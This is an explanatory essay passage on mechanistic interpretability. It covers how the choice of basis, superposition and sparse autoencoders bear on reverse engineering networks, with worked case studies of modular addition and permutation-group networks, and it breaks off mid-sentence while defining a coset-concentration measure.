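# Reverse engineering neural networks when the right basis is not known in advance

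## What a basis is and why the choice matters

A neural network is a program made of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit some task. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and still understand almost nothing about how the network gets its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain this. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines it as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms".

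The term "reverse engineering" comes from software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that, unlike a compiled program, a network never had source code. Training produces the parameters directly from a goal, so there is no source code to check a proposed explanation against, and no guarantee that the network's parts match ideas people have names for.

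Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. The most famous ones do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Mathematicians understood that task long before anyone trained a network on it. Whether researchers can do the same for a task nobody understands depends largely on finding a good set of coordinates, called a basis, for the numbers inside the network.

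### Weights, activations and neurons

A network processes its input in layers. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, write a single layer as

σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. Training sets W and b, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Each row of W gives one weighted sum of the incoming numbers. The function σ, the nonlinearity, then acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is one position in that list: one weighted sum, followed by one application of σ.

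Without σ, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because multiplying by a single table of weights can always give the same result as multiplying by two in a row.

### One function in two bases

A 512-neuron layer produces 512 activations on each input, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. In the neuron basis, each neuron has its own axis. If we rotate the axes, the same point has different coordinates.

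A much smaller case shows how much this can matter. Take the function cos(2πx/5) on the numbers x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Listed in the ordinary way, its values are roughly

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

and none of them is zero. The Fourier basis describes the same list as a mixture of waves. For five points it has five members: a constant, a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle over the five points, and a cosine and a sine that complete two. In these coordinates the function is

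0, 1, 0, 0, 0

because it simply is the second member. Someone who saw only the first list might take it for noise.

The Fourier basis is not always better. A function that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere has one nonzero entry in the ordinary listing and three in the Fourier basis (1/5 for the constant and 2/5 for each of the two cosines). Any list of numbers has only one nonzero entry in a basis built around that list, so a simple description is not evidence for a basis unless the same basis simplifies many activations or weights at once.

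Shifting the cosine by one step gives 0.309 times the slow cosine plus 0.951 times the slow sine, so the shifted function needs two coordinates but still only one frequency. A frequency therefore corresponds to a plane, and the choice of axes within that plane is a convention.

The basis also determines what it means to remove a part. In ablation, a standard test in the field, researchers delete part of a network, often by setting activations to zero, and check whether the behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Deleting one entry from the list above leaves four of the five values intact, but deleting one frequency removes the whole function.

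### When neurons are the natural coordinates

Neurons are the obvious coordinates to try first, and in some layers there is a mathematical reason to prefer them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two different inputs give them the weighted sums (3, 1) and (3, 2). ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged. But rotating the plane by a quarter turn before applying ReLU changes the pairs to (−1, 3) and (−2, 3). ReLU then turns both into (0, 3), so every later layer receives the same values for both inputs. Swapping the two neurons or doubling one of them loses no information, because the next layer's weights can reverse the change.

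Godfrey and colleagues prove the general version. With ReLU, a later matrix can always undo an invertible change of coordinates only if the change reorders the neurons, rescales them by positive amounts, or both. With no nonlinearity, it can undo every invertible change. They also transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reorderings and rescalings reduced accuracy significantly less than random rotations did.

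Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special in this way. They add that it only makes sense to ask whether neurons are interpretable if the basis is privileged, and that even then they may not be. There is some evidence that training uses the special directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers changed which directions the activation function singled out, and the network's representations tended to move with them. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in image models that correspond to concepts people recognise. Where a ReLU acted on the layer's output, single neurons matched such concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons did. In two networks with no activation function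 at that point, mixtures matched them just as often.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains spaces of both sorts. Its neurons sit in MLP layers, where a nonlinearity acts on each one. The MLP layers, and the attention layers that move information between words, read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Everything that enters or leaves the stream passes through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match, which gives the same function in different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced one normalisation step that depended slightly on the coordinates, then rotated a trained language model's stream in this way and found that its prediction error barely changed.

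But in a typical layer of their trained models, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values on some inputs, where an arbitrary basis should have spread large values evenly. When the researchers built fixed random rotations into the model before training, it learned equally well and the extremes disappeared from the stream. They mainly suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in small language models, and the special coordinates did not appear. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for LoRA, a method that adjusts a trained model through pairs of small matrices. Gradient descent treats rotated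 versions of those matrices alike, while Adam does so only for reorderings and changes of sign.

So a coordinate can stand out because of the training process, even though the function the network computes does not depend on that coordinate. Anyone who treats a striking coordinate as a clue to the algorithm has to rule out this possibility.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers hope to find features along the right directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Definitions vary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues started from properties that people had recognised in neurons, whereas the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a broader usage that includes any measurable property, whether or not a human could interpret it.

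If each feature has its own direction, a network with m neurons would seem to have room for m features. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how it can hold more. The model in that paper squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When a network with two dimensions is trained on five features that are active most of the time, it represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse (each one is usually zero), it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

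Neighbouring feature directions are 72 degrees apart, so when only the first feature is active, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Subtracting 0.309 from each and applying ReLU leaves only the first. When two features that are not neighbours are active together, their directions add up to a vector that points towards the feature between them, so that absent feature gets the highest reading. Sparse features are seldom active together, so this error is rare enough for the arrangement to work.

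A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one cause, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity can also occur when a network has no more features than neurons and represents them along axes rotated relative to the neurons. Every neuron then responds to a mixture of features, but finding the right rotation gives a basis that separates them. Under superposition, no rotation can separate all the features, because there are more feature directions than the space has dimensions.

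Researchers dispute how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open language model have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with ablations. In another model, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. In a large network, however, the small share that remains is still a lot of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the error increase at 2.9%. In each of the four families of dense models (those that use all their weights on every input), larger models needed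 a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word fragment as the smallest. Neither measurement shows what the remaining neurons represent.

### Two strategies

One way to find the right directions is to infer them from the task. A researcher who knows that a network does modular addition (adding as on a clock face) can guess that it uses waves, rewrite the weights in the Fourier basis, check whether a few frequencies dominate, and ablate those frequencies to see whether the network fails. This hypothesis-driven analysis makes predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but a researcher may find the structure that the guess suggested and miss another that fits as well or better. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda says that researchers can work from hypotheses and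 still be surprised, and he advises having several before starting. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help a researcher who can't think of any.

The alternative is unsupervised basis discovery, which picks out directions by an automatic criterion and leaves interpreting them until afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) gives the main argument for it: networks may represent the world in ways unlike ours, so researchers should find out what roles a network's parts play rather than assume them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adds the more practical reason that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with single coordinates.

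The tool in that paper's title, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector a into a much longer list f and then rebuilds a from it:

f = ReLU(Ea + c), â = Df + d

Training makes â close to a while penalising large or numerous entries in f. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and D can have far more columns than the original space has dimensions, which is necessary if features are in superposition. This general approach is called dictionary learning. People or other AI models then look at the inputs that activate each entry of f and try to describe what it represents.

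Cammarata objects that this depends more on hypotheses than it appears to. Cammarata argues that dictionary learning starts with a list of supposed features and builds ever more elaborate machinery to extract them, usually ignoring the original network, and that it is better to study the neurons and their connections directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this position some support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they find that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. But choosing neurons is also choosing a basis, and the mathematical argument for that choice does not extend to the residual stream.

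### Three kinds of prior knowledge

It is hard to settle which strategy needs less prior knowledge without separating the term's several meanings.

Knowing the task means knowing what the network was trained to do, in this case to add two numbers on a clock face. Knowing the mathematics means knowing what makes the task tractable, here that representing the numbers as waves turns addition into rotation. People often know the task without knowing the mathematics. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but there is no formula for who is winning. Discovery methods also rely on assumptions about the form of the answer, for instance that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. These assumptions apply even when the researcher knows nothing about the task.

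The pentagon shows that such assumptions can decide the result. Suppose a network represents the numbers 0 to 4 by the pair cos(2πx/5), sin(2πx/5). The five numbers lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, the same figure that five features in superposition make. Someone who knows about clock arithmetic will describe it with two waves. A sparse autoencoder trained on those five points will tend towards five separate directions, one per number, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas the waves usually need two. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the waves also show why adding 1 moves every number one corner along. The sparsity penalty does not reward this, although an explanation of addition needs it.

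## Modular addition: a task whose mathematics was known

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to take two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The transformer had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it repeatedly on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues first had to find out how the trained network adds.

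The network receives each number as a one-hot list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56. The embedding, a table of learned weights, converts each list into 128 numbers, which the rest of the network uses.

### The algorithm, with one sum worked by hand

The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock with five hours, each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 is 216 degrees and 4 is 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, or two hours past the top. This matches the remainder of 2 when 3 + 4 is divided by 5. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because angles repeat after a full turn.

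Inside the network, each angle takes the form of a cosine and a sine. Writing w for the angle of one hour, the embedding supplies

cos(3w) = −0.809, sin(3w) = −0.588
cos(4w) = 0.309, sin(4w) = −0.951

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (up to rounding)

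These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. Finally the network gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and the highest score wins:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For c = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 the scores are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, so the answer is 2.

The middle step is the hard one for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. The first step only needs a lookup table. In the last step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the network can store them as weights.

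With 113 numbers there are 56 different frequencies to choose from. Frequency k sets w to k/113 of a full turn. Any k from 1 to 56 gives the right answer the top score of 1, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full turn. The trained network adds the scores from five frequencies, and at one of the others, 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

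### Where the Fourier basis came in

The first clue was visible without Fourier analysis: plotting a neuron's activations or the attention weights as a grid of colours, with a along one side and b along the other, shows a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. The paper's contributions statement credits Tom Lieberum with finding this periodicity. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum write-up that preceded the paper, Nanda and Lieberum say it was why they turned to Fourier methods, which suit functions that repeat.

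The network learned the repetition on its own, but the researchers made it visible as stripes by putting the numbers in order along the sides of the grid. The one-hot inputs don't encode that order. Someone studying the same network with 113 unlabelled symbols in place of the numbers would have had no reason to choose it, and in a random order the stripes would have looked like noise.

From then on, the researchers applied Fourier analysis themselves and checked at each step whether the result was simple. Nanda and colleagues first rewrote the embedding in the Fourier basis. Any table of numbers can be rewritten this way, so the rewriting alone is not evidence of Fourier structure. But only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An embedding unrelated to waves would have spread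 its strength over all 56.

They found the same five frequencies at the output end of the network. The table that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores could have 113 independent directions, but it has approximately ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. What these leave out has less than 0.55% of the table's size. The number of directions doesn't depend on the choice of basis, so a researcher could have found it with standard linear algebra, without knowing to look for waves. Identifying the ten directions as cosines and sines required the Fourier transform.

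Next, the researchers examined what the neurons feed into those ten directions. The algorithm predicts cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and multiples of these functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance across inputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made from waves of a single frequency and their products accounted for over 85% of the neuron's variance. The researchers chose this family of formulas, but that choice did not force each neuron to depend on a single frequency.

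They then fitted the final scores, for all pairs and all answers, with a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), which captured 95% of the variance. When they replaced the real scores with the fitted ones, the network's error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the 5% left out had been increasing the error overall.

Ablation gave the most direct test. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error significantly, while deleting any other single frequency did no harm. Deleting everything outside the five cut the error by 70%, though it should have hurt the network if the network had also been using some unrelated method. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output and keeping the rest made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

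Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study the training run. In earlier saved copies of the network, they measured how much performance on the training pairs depended on the five frequencies. This dependence grew steadily from about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network had been building the general method before the jump, which came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. However, Nanda conceded to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that they could build these measures only after they had understood the final network, which limits their use for spotting an unfamiliar ability as it forms.

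Some parts remain unexplained. Nobody has said why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use, and 79 neurons fit the single-frequency formula less well. In a later forum review of the work, Nanda wrote that the team did not fully understand some details of even this model.

### Was the algorithm predictable?

Nanda stressed in the write-up that he neither predicted the algorithm nor did anything to encourage the network to learn it. He told Filan that working it out took a week and a half of studying the weights, plus another week or two of refinement, and that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He also said that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with the same algorithm independently, so the discovery didn't depend on one person's lucky inspiration. Filan responded that the algorithm makes a lot of sense once you see it.

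One reader of the write-up argued that the Fourier basis should not have been a surprise at all, because of the one-hot inputs. On the five-hour clock, 3 is the list 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4 is the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The network has to turn these into the list for 2, which is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Mathematicians know this operation as convolution. It combines two lists f and g into a third whose entry at position t is

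the sum over s of f(t − s) × g(s)

If f marks a and g marks b, the only nonzero term in their convolution has s = b and t − s = a, so the result marks a + b. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one in which every convolution on the clock becomes a set of separate multiplications, one for each frequency, so anyone who saw the task as convolution would have tried Fourier analysis first.

Others replied that the same argument would apply to ordinary addition, without the wrapping around, because that is also a convolution of one-hot lists. Yet a network could plausibly learn ordinary addition by turning each label back into a size and adding the sizes. So the argument has to rely on the wrapping around as well as the convolution, and even then it shows which basis makes the task easy, not what training will produce.

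Both sides are partly right. Nanda did not predict the answer, even though he knew exactly what the task was, had a background in mathematics and had every theorem he needed within reach. But once the stripes were visible, the team could use a mature theory of repeating functions to analyze them. Without that theory, they would have had no obvious next step.

In a list of open problems for people entering the field, Nanda guessed that none of the Fourier part would generalise to other problems, though some of the insights and the general way of thinking would. He called modular addition weird. He was a little more hopeful when he spoke to Filan. By then he had found suggestive evidence of sparse Fourier structure in a small transformer that adds ordinary decimal numbers, and he was supervising a project that extended the algorithm to other groups, including permutations.

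### Would principal component analysis have found the circles?

If nobody had thought of Fourier analysis, an obvious method to try would have been principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to look for structure in data without a hypothesis. The embedding represents each number as a point in a 128-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on.

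In some networks, principal components are enough to reveal the circles. Nanda and Lieberum mention that earlier work on grokking had plotted an embedding along its first two principal components and seen a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and took the components in pairs, first and second, third and fourth, fifth and sixth. Each pair gave a circle. The frequency of each circle is the number of places between 0 and 1 around it, which was 17 in one case.

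But in the network that adds modulo 113, the first two principal components belonged to different frequencies, so plotting one against the other gave no circle. PCA had found waves but had not paired them by frequency. This failure is fairly mild, because a patient researcher could try other pairs.

A worse one is possible when several frequencies have nearly the same strength, because variance is all that PCA has to go on. Take the five-hour clock again and let the embedding use both of its frequencies equally, so that each number a becomes four coordinates (angles in degrees):

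cos(72a), sin(72a), cos(144a), sin(144a)

Over the five numbers, each coordinate has a variance of exactly one half and no two are correlated. The cloud therefore varies equally in every direction, and any four directions at right angles are a correct output of PCA. One such output starts with the direction midway between the two cosines, followed by the direction midway between the two sines. Plotted on those two, the numbers land here:

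| Number | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −1.09 |

Four of the five points lie on one vertical line, so together they do not look like a clock, although rotating the same four coordinates gives two regular pentagons. The Fourier basis separates the two frequencies regardless of their strengths, because it sorts waves by how often they repeat.

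Exact ties in variance are unlikely in a trained network, but near ties do occur. Nanda and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency came through in the readings from the MLP layer, and got about 44 for frequency 14, 42 for frequency 35, 45 for frequency 41, and 67 and 63 for the other two. Variance is proportional to the square of strength, so frequencies 14 and 41 differ in variance by only about 3%. PCA could use even that small difference in perfectly clean data, but real activations also contain variation that the waves don't account for, and a little of it can be enough to mix directions whose variances are so close. PCA would then still find the right ten-dimensional space, but could return arbitrary mixtures of the waves inside it. Nanda offered Filan a similar guess about an analysis of how language models' errors change during training: the individual components were probably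 not interpretable, but some interpretable basis probably spanned the first few.

One could undo the mixing without referring to waves by looking for planes that stay the same when 1 is added to every number. Adding 1 rotates each true circle within its own plane but moves a mixed plane to a different one. This method requires knowing or guessing that adding 1 is a symmetry of the task.

Someone using PCA would therefore probably have found circles in many of these networks, if they labelled the points with numbers and noticed the order. They would still have had to work out what the network does with the circles, and even researchers who had the Fourier basis disagreed about that.

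### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer. The first had ordinary attention, like the network modulo 113. The second had fixed attention weights, so its attention could not multiply one input by the other. Both kinds learned to add and placed the numbers on circles, but according to Zhong and colleagues, only the first used the algorithm described above, which they named the Clock. They named the second kind's algorithm the Pizza.

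The Pizza starts by averaging. It takes the two points on the circle and finds the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the second brackets depends only on the sum and fixes a line through the centre. The factor in front depends only on the difference and fixes how far along the line the midpoint falls, and on which side of the centre. On the five-hour clock, 3 + 4, 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 all make 2. Their midpoints are at 252, 72 and 72 degrees, at distances of 0.809, 1 and 0.309 from the centre. The first is directly opposite the other two, so all three are on one line. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

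To get the answer, the network has to find the line the midpoint is on, ignoring which side of the centre it is on. This takes an absolute value instead of the multiplication the Clock needs. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

A Pizza therefore favours the correct answer by a smaller margin when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, and it fails when they are opposite. On an ordinary clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A clock with a prime number of hours has no exact opposites, but near-opposites can still cause errors. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only its strongest circle left, and 91.4% with three circles. The ordinary network got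 every sum right with three.

The extra factor makes the accounts easy to tell apart in principle. The score of the correct answer depended heavily on the difference between the inputs in the fixed-attention network, and much less in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had only the Clock in mind would have had a formula that used the correct basis and frequencies and explained three quarters of the variance, and might well have attributed the rest to noise.

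Zhong and colleagues also gradually varied the amount of attention between the two designs, and found sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that these are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you split a large modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no factors, so the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder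 after division by 13 is 10, the number is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a class of numbers spaced evenly around the circle.

Because 113 is prime, the numbers modulo 113 have no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate ones. A cosine wave of frequency 14 takes the values 1, 0.998 and 0.994 at 0, 8 and 16, so a neuron with that frequency responds almost equally to numbers that are 8 apart. At frequency 35, the same holds for numbers that are 42 apart, since 35 × 42 is one more than a multiple of 113. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and the correct answer is in all of them.

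This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a 50% chance and δ = 0.1, this comes to four frequencies. More importantly, m grows only logarithmically with n. They counted frequencies in transformers of both designs and in plain MLPs, over prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts well. The main exception was a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency.

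The prediction about numbers is a success, since neither the Clock nor the Pizza account included it. The claim about cosets is weaker than it sounds, because a first-layer neuron that follows a wave more or less has to activate on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues allow an approximate coset to be a run of any length, and a wave is always positive over some run of numbers if one counts in the right steps. The support for their account therefore comes from their finding that neurons follow waves across architectures, depths and random starting points. They say that they are working at a higher level of description, and compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Someone who wants to know what the attention heads do will still care whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza.

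In December 2025 an overlapping team went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that even at the lower level, the two designs do the same thing. They start from the weighted sum that a first-layer neuron receives before ReLU acts on it, which in all these networks is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal, the sum becomes

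cos φ × (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ × (sin(wa) + sin(wb))

All neurons with that frequency then depend on the two quantities in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The points don't form the Clock's circle in either case.

A neuron with equal shifts responds most strongly when a = b, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked where the strongest responses occurred in 703 trained networks of each design. With both ordinary and fixed attention, these responses were concentrated at or near a = b, and the two distributions were almost indistinguishable. They also downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, sorted the neurons by frequency with a Fourier transform, and ran PCA on a group that shared a frequency. Two components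 explained more than 99% of the variance, and the supposed Clock had the same filled disc as the Pizza. A plain MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side gave a torus instead, with four components that each explained about 25% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

This is strong evidence about what goes into the neurons, but it contradicts only part of the original explanation. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a+b)) in what comes out of the neurons, after ReLU, and a network can start from a disc and still produce that output. The dispute is about where the multiplication happens. Nanda and colleagues reported that two of the four attention heads multiply waves together, and the earlier write-up also attributed part of the multiplication to ReLU. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, ReLU does most of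 it in both designs. However, their experiments used modulus 59 and different training settings, so they have not shown directly that the original network modulo 113 works this way.

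## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same networks

Adding on a clock face is one case of a more general task. A group is a set of operations, such as turning a clock hand by a whole number of hours, in which any two combine to give another operation in the set and each can be undone. In 2023 and 2024, three teams published studies of networks trained on a different group, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The teams used the same task and network design and could draw on textbook mathematics that describes the group completely, but they arrived at three different explanations.

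### Groups, cosets and representations

There are six ways to reorder three objects in places 1, 2 and 3, called permutations: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move each one place along in either direction, with the end object going round to the other end (two ways). The product ab means doing b first and then a. The order matters, unlike in addition on a clock, where 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are the same. For example, if b swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 and a swaps those in places 2 and 3, then ab takes the object in place 1 to place 3, while ba takes it to place 2.

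A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. Among the six permutations of three objects, doing nothing and swapping places 1 and 2 form a subgroup, because no combination of them moves the object in place 3. Following both with the same permutation gives a left coset. Both results send the object in place 3 wherever that permutation sends it, so left cosets sort the six permutations by where that object ends up. Applying the same permutation before both gives a right coset, and right cosets sort the six by which object ends up in place 3. With five objects, the permutations that leave one particular place alone form a subgroup of 24, which has five left cosets and five right cosets.

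The even permutations, those made of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. It has only two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones. Combining two permutations of the same kind gives an even one, and combining two of different kinds gives an odd one.

A representation gives each element of a group a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. For the permutations of three objects, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a point (x, y, z). This representation splits into two smaller ones. Shuffling does not move a point with three equal coordinates, so the line of such points gives one of them. The other acts on the plane at right angles to that line. The three coordinate axes, projected onto this plane, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle.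 These rotations and reflections can be written as 2 × 2 matrices. No line in the plane stays in place under all six, so the representation cannot be split further and is called irreducible.

With five objects, the same steps give the standard representation, a set of 4 × 4 matrices that shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. There are seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these sizes add up to 120, and the matrix entries form a complete basis for lists of 120 numbers, one number per permutation. This basis is the counterpart of the Fourier basis for a clock, where each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation made of rotations.

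### Multiplying matrices

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, introduced the task. They gave each permutation its own symbol, so the network had no information about what any permutation does to the objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, then trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c is

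score(c) = sum over neurons of u(c) × ReLU(l(a) + r(b))

where l, r and u are lists of 120 learned numbers, and each neuron has its own three lists. An explanation has to describe what is in the lists and how the neurons work together.

The project began with a conversation at a party. Chughtai and colleagues credit Joe Benton and Sam Marks with seeing the connection to representation theory, and Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. It has three steps:

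1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and take the trace (the sum of the entries on the diagonal).

The trace is highest when c is the right answer. In the standard representation, it equals the number of objects left in place, minus 1. If c equals ab, undoing c and then doing ab leaves all five objects in place, so the trace is 4. If c differs from ab by one swap, the trace is 2. The algorithm for modular addition is a special case, because the trace of a rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle.

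The network's scores correlated with the traces of only two representations, the standard one (0.767) and the sign (0.509), which together explained 84.8% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the real scores with an approximation based on these two traces, the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, fell by 70%. The lists l and r varied in only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for each of the 16 matrix entries of the standard representation and one for the single entry of the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign and two were never active.

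The ablation results were consistent with this. Deleting the standard part of ρ(ab) from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 from random guessing. Deleting the parts that depended on a alone or b alone made no difference.

The second step, multiplying the matrices, was the weak point. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons multiply signs and expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but they did not show that it does. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons matched ρ(ab). Another 76.7% matched a alone or b alone, and they guessed that the remaining 12.1% was a by-product of imperfect multiplication.

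### Testing for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design. They too began with representations, which guided the first half of their investigation. Then they plotted a histogram of one neuron's input from each left-hand permutation a. The values fell into a few tight clumps, and the permutations in each clump formed a coset of a subgroup of 20 permutations.

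To find out how common this was, they defined a measure of coset concentration. For a subgroup H and one of a neuron's lists f, it is

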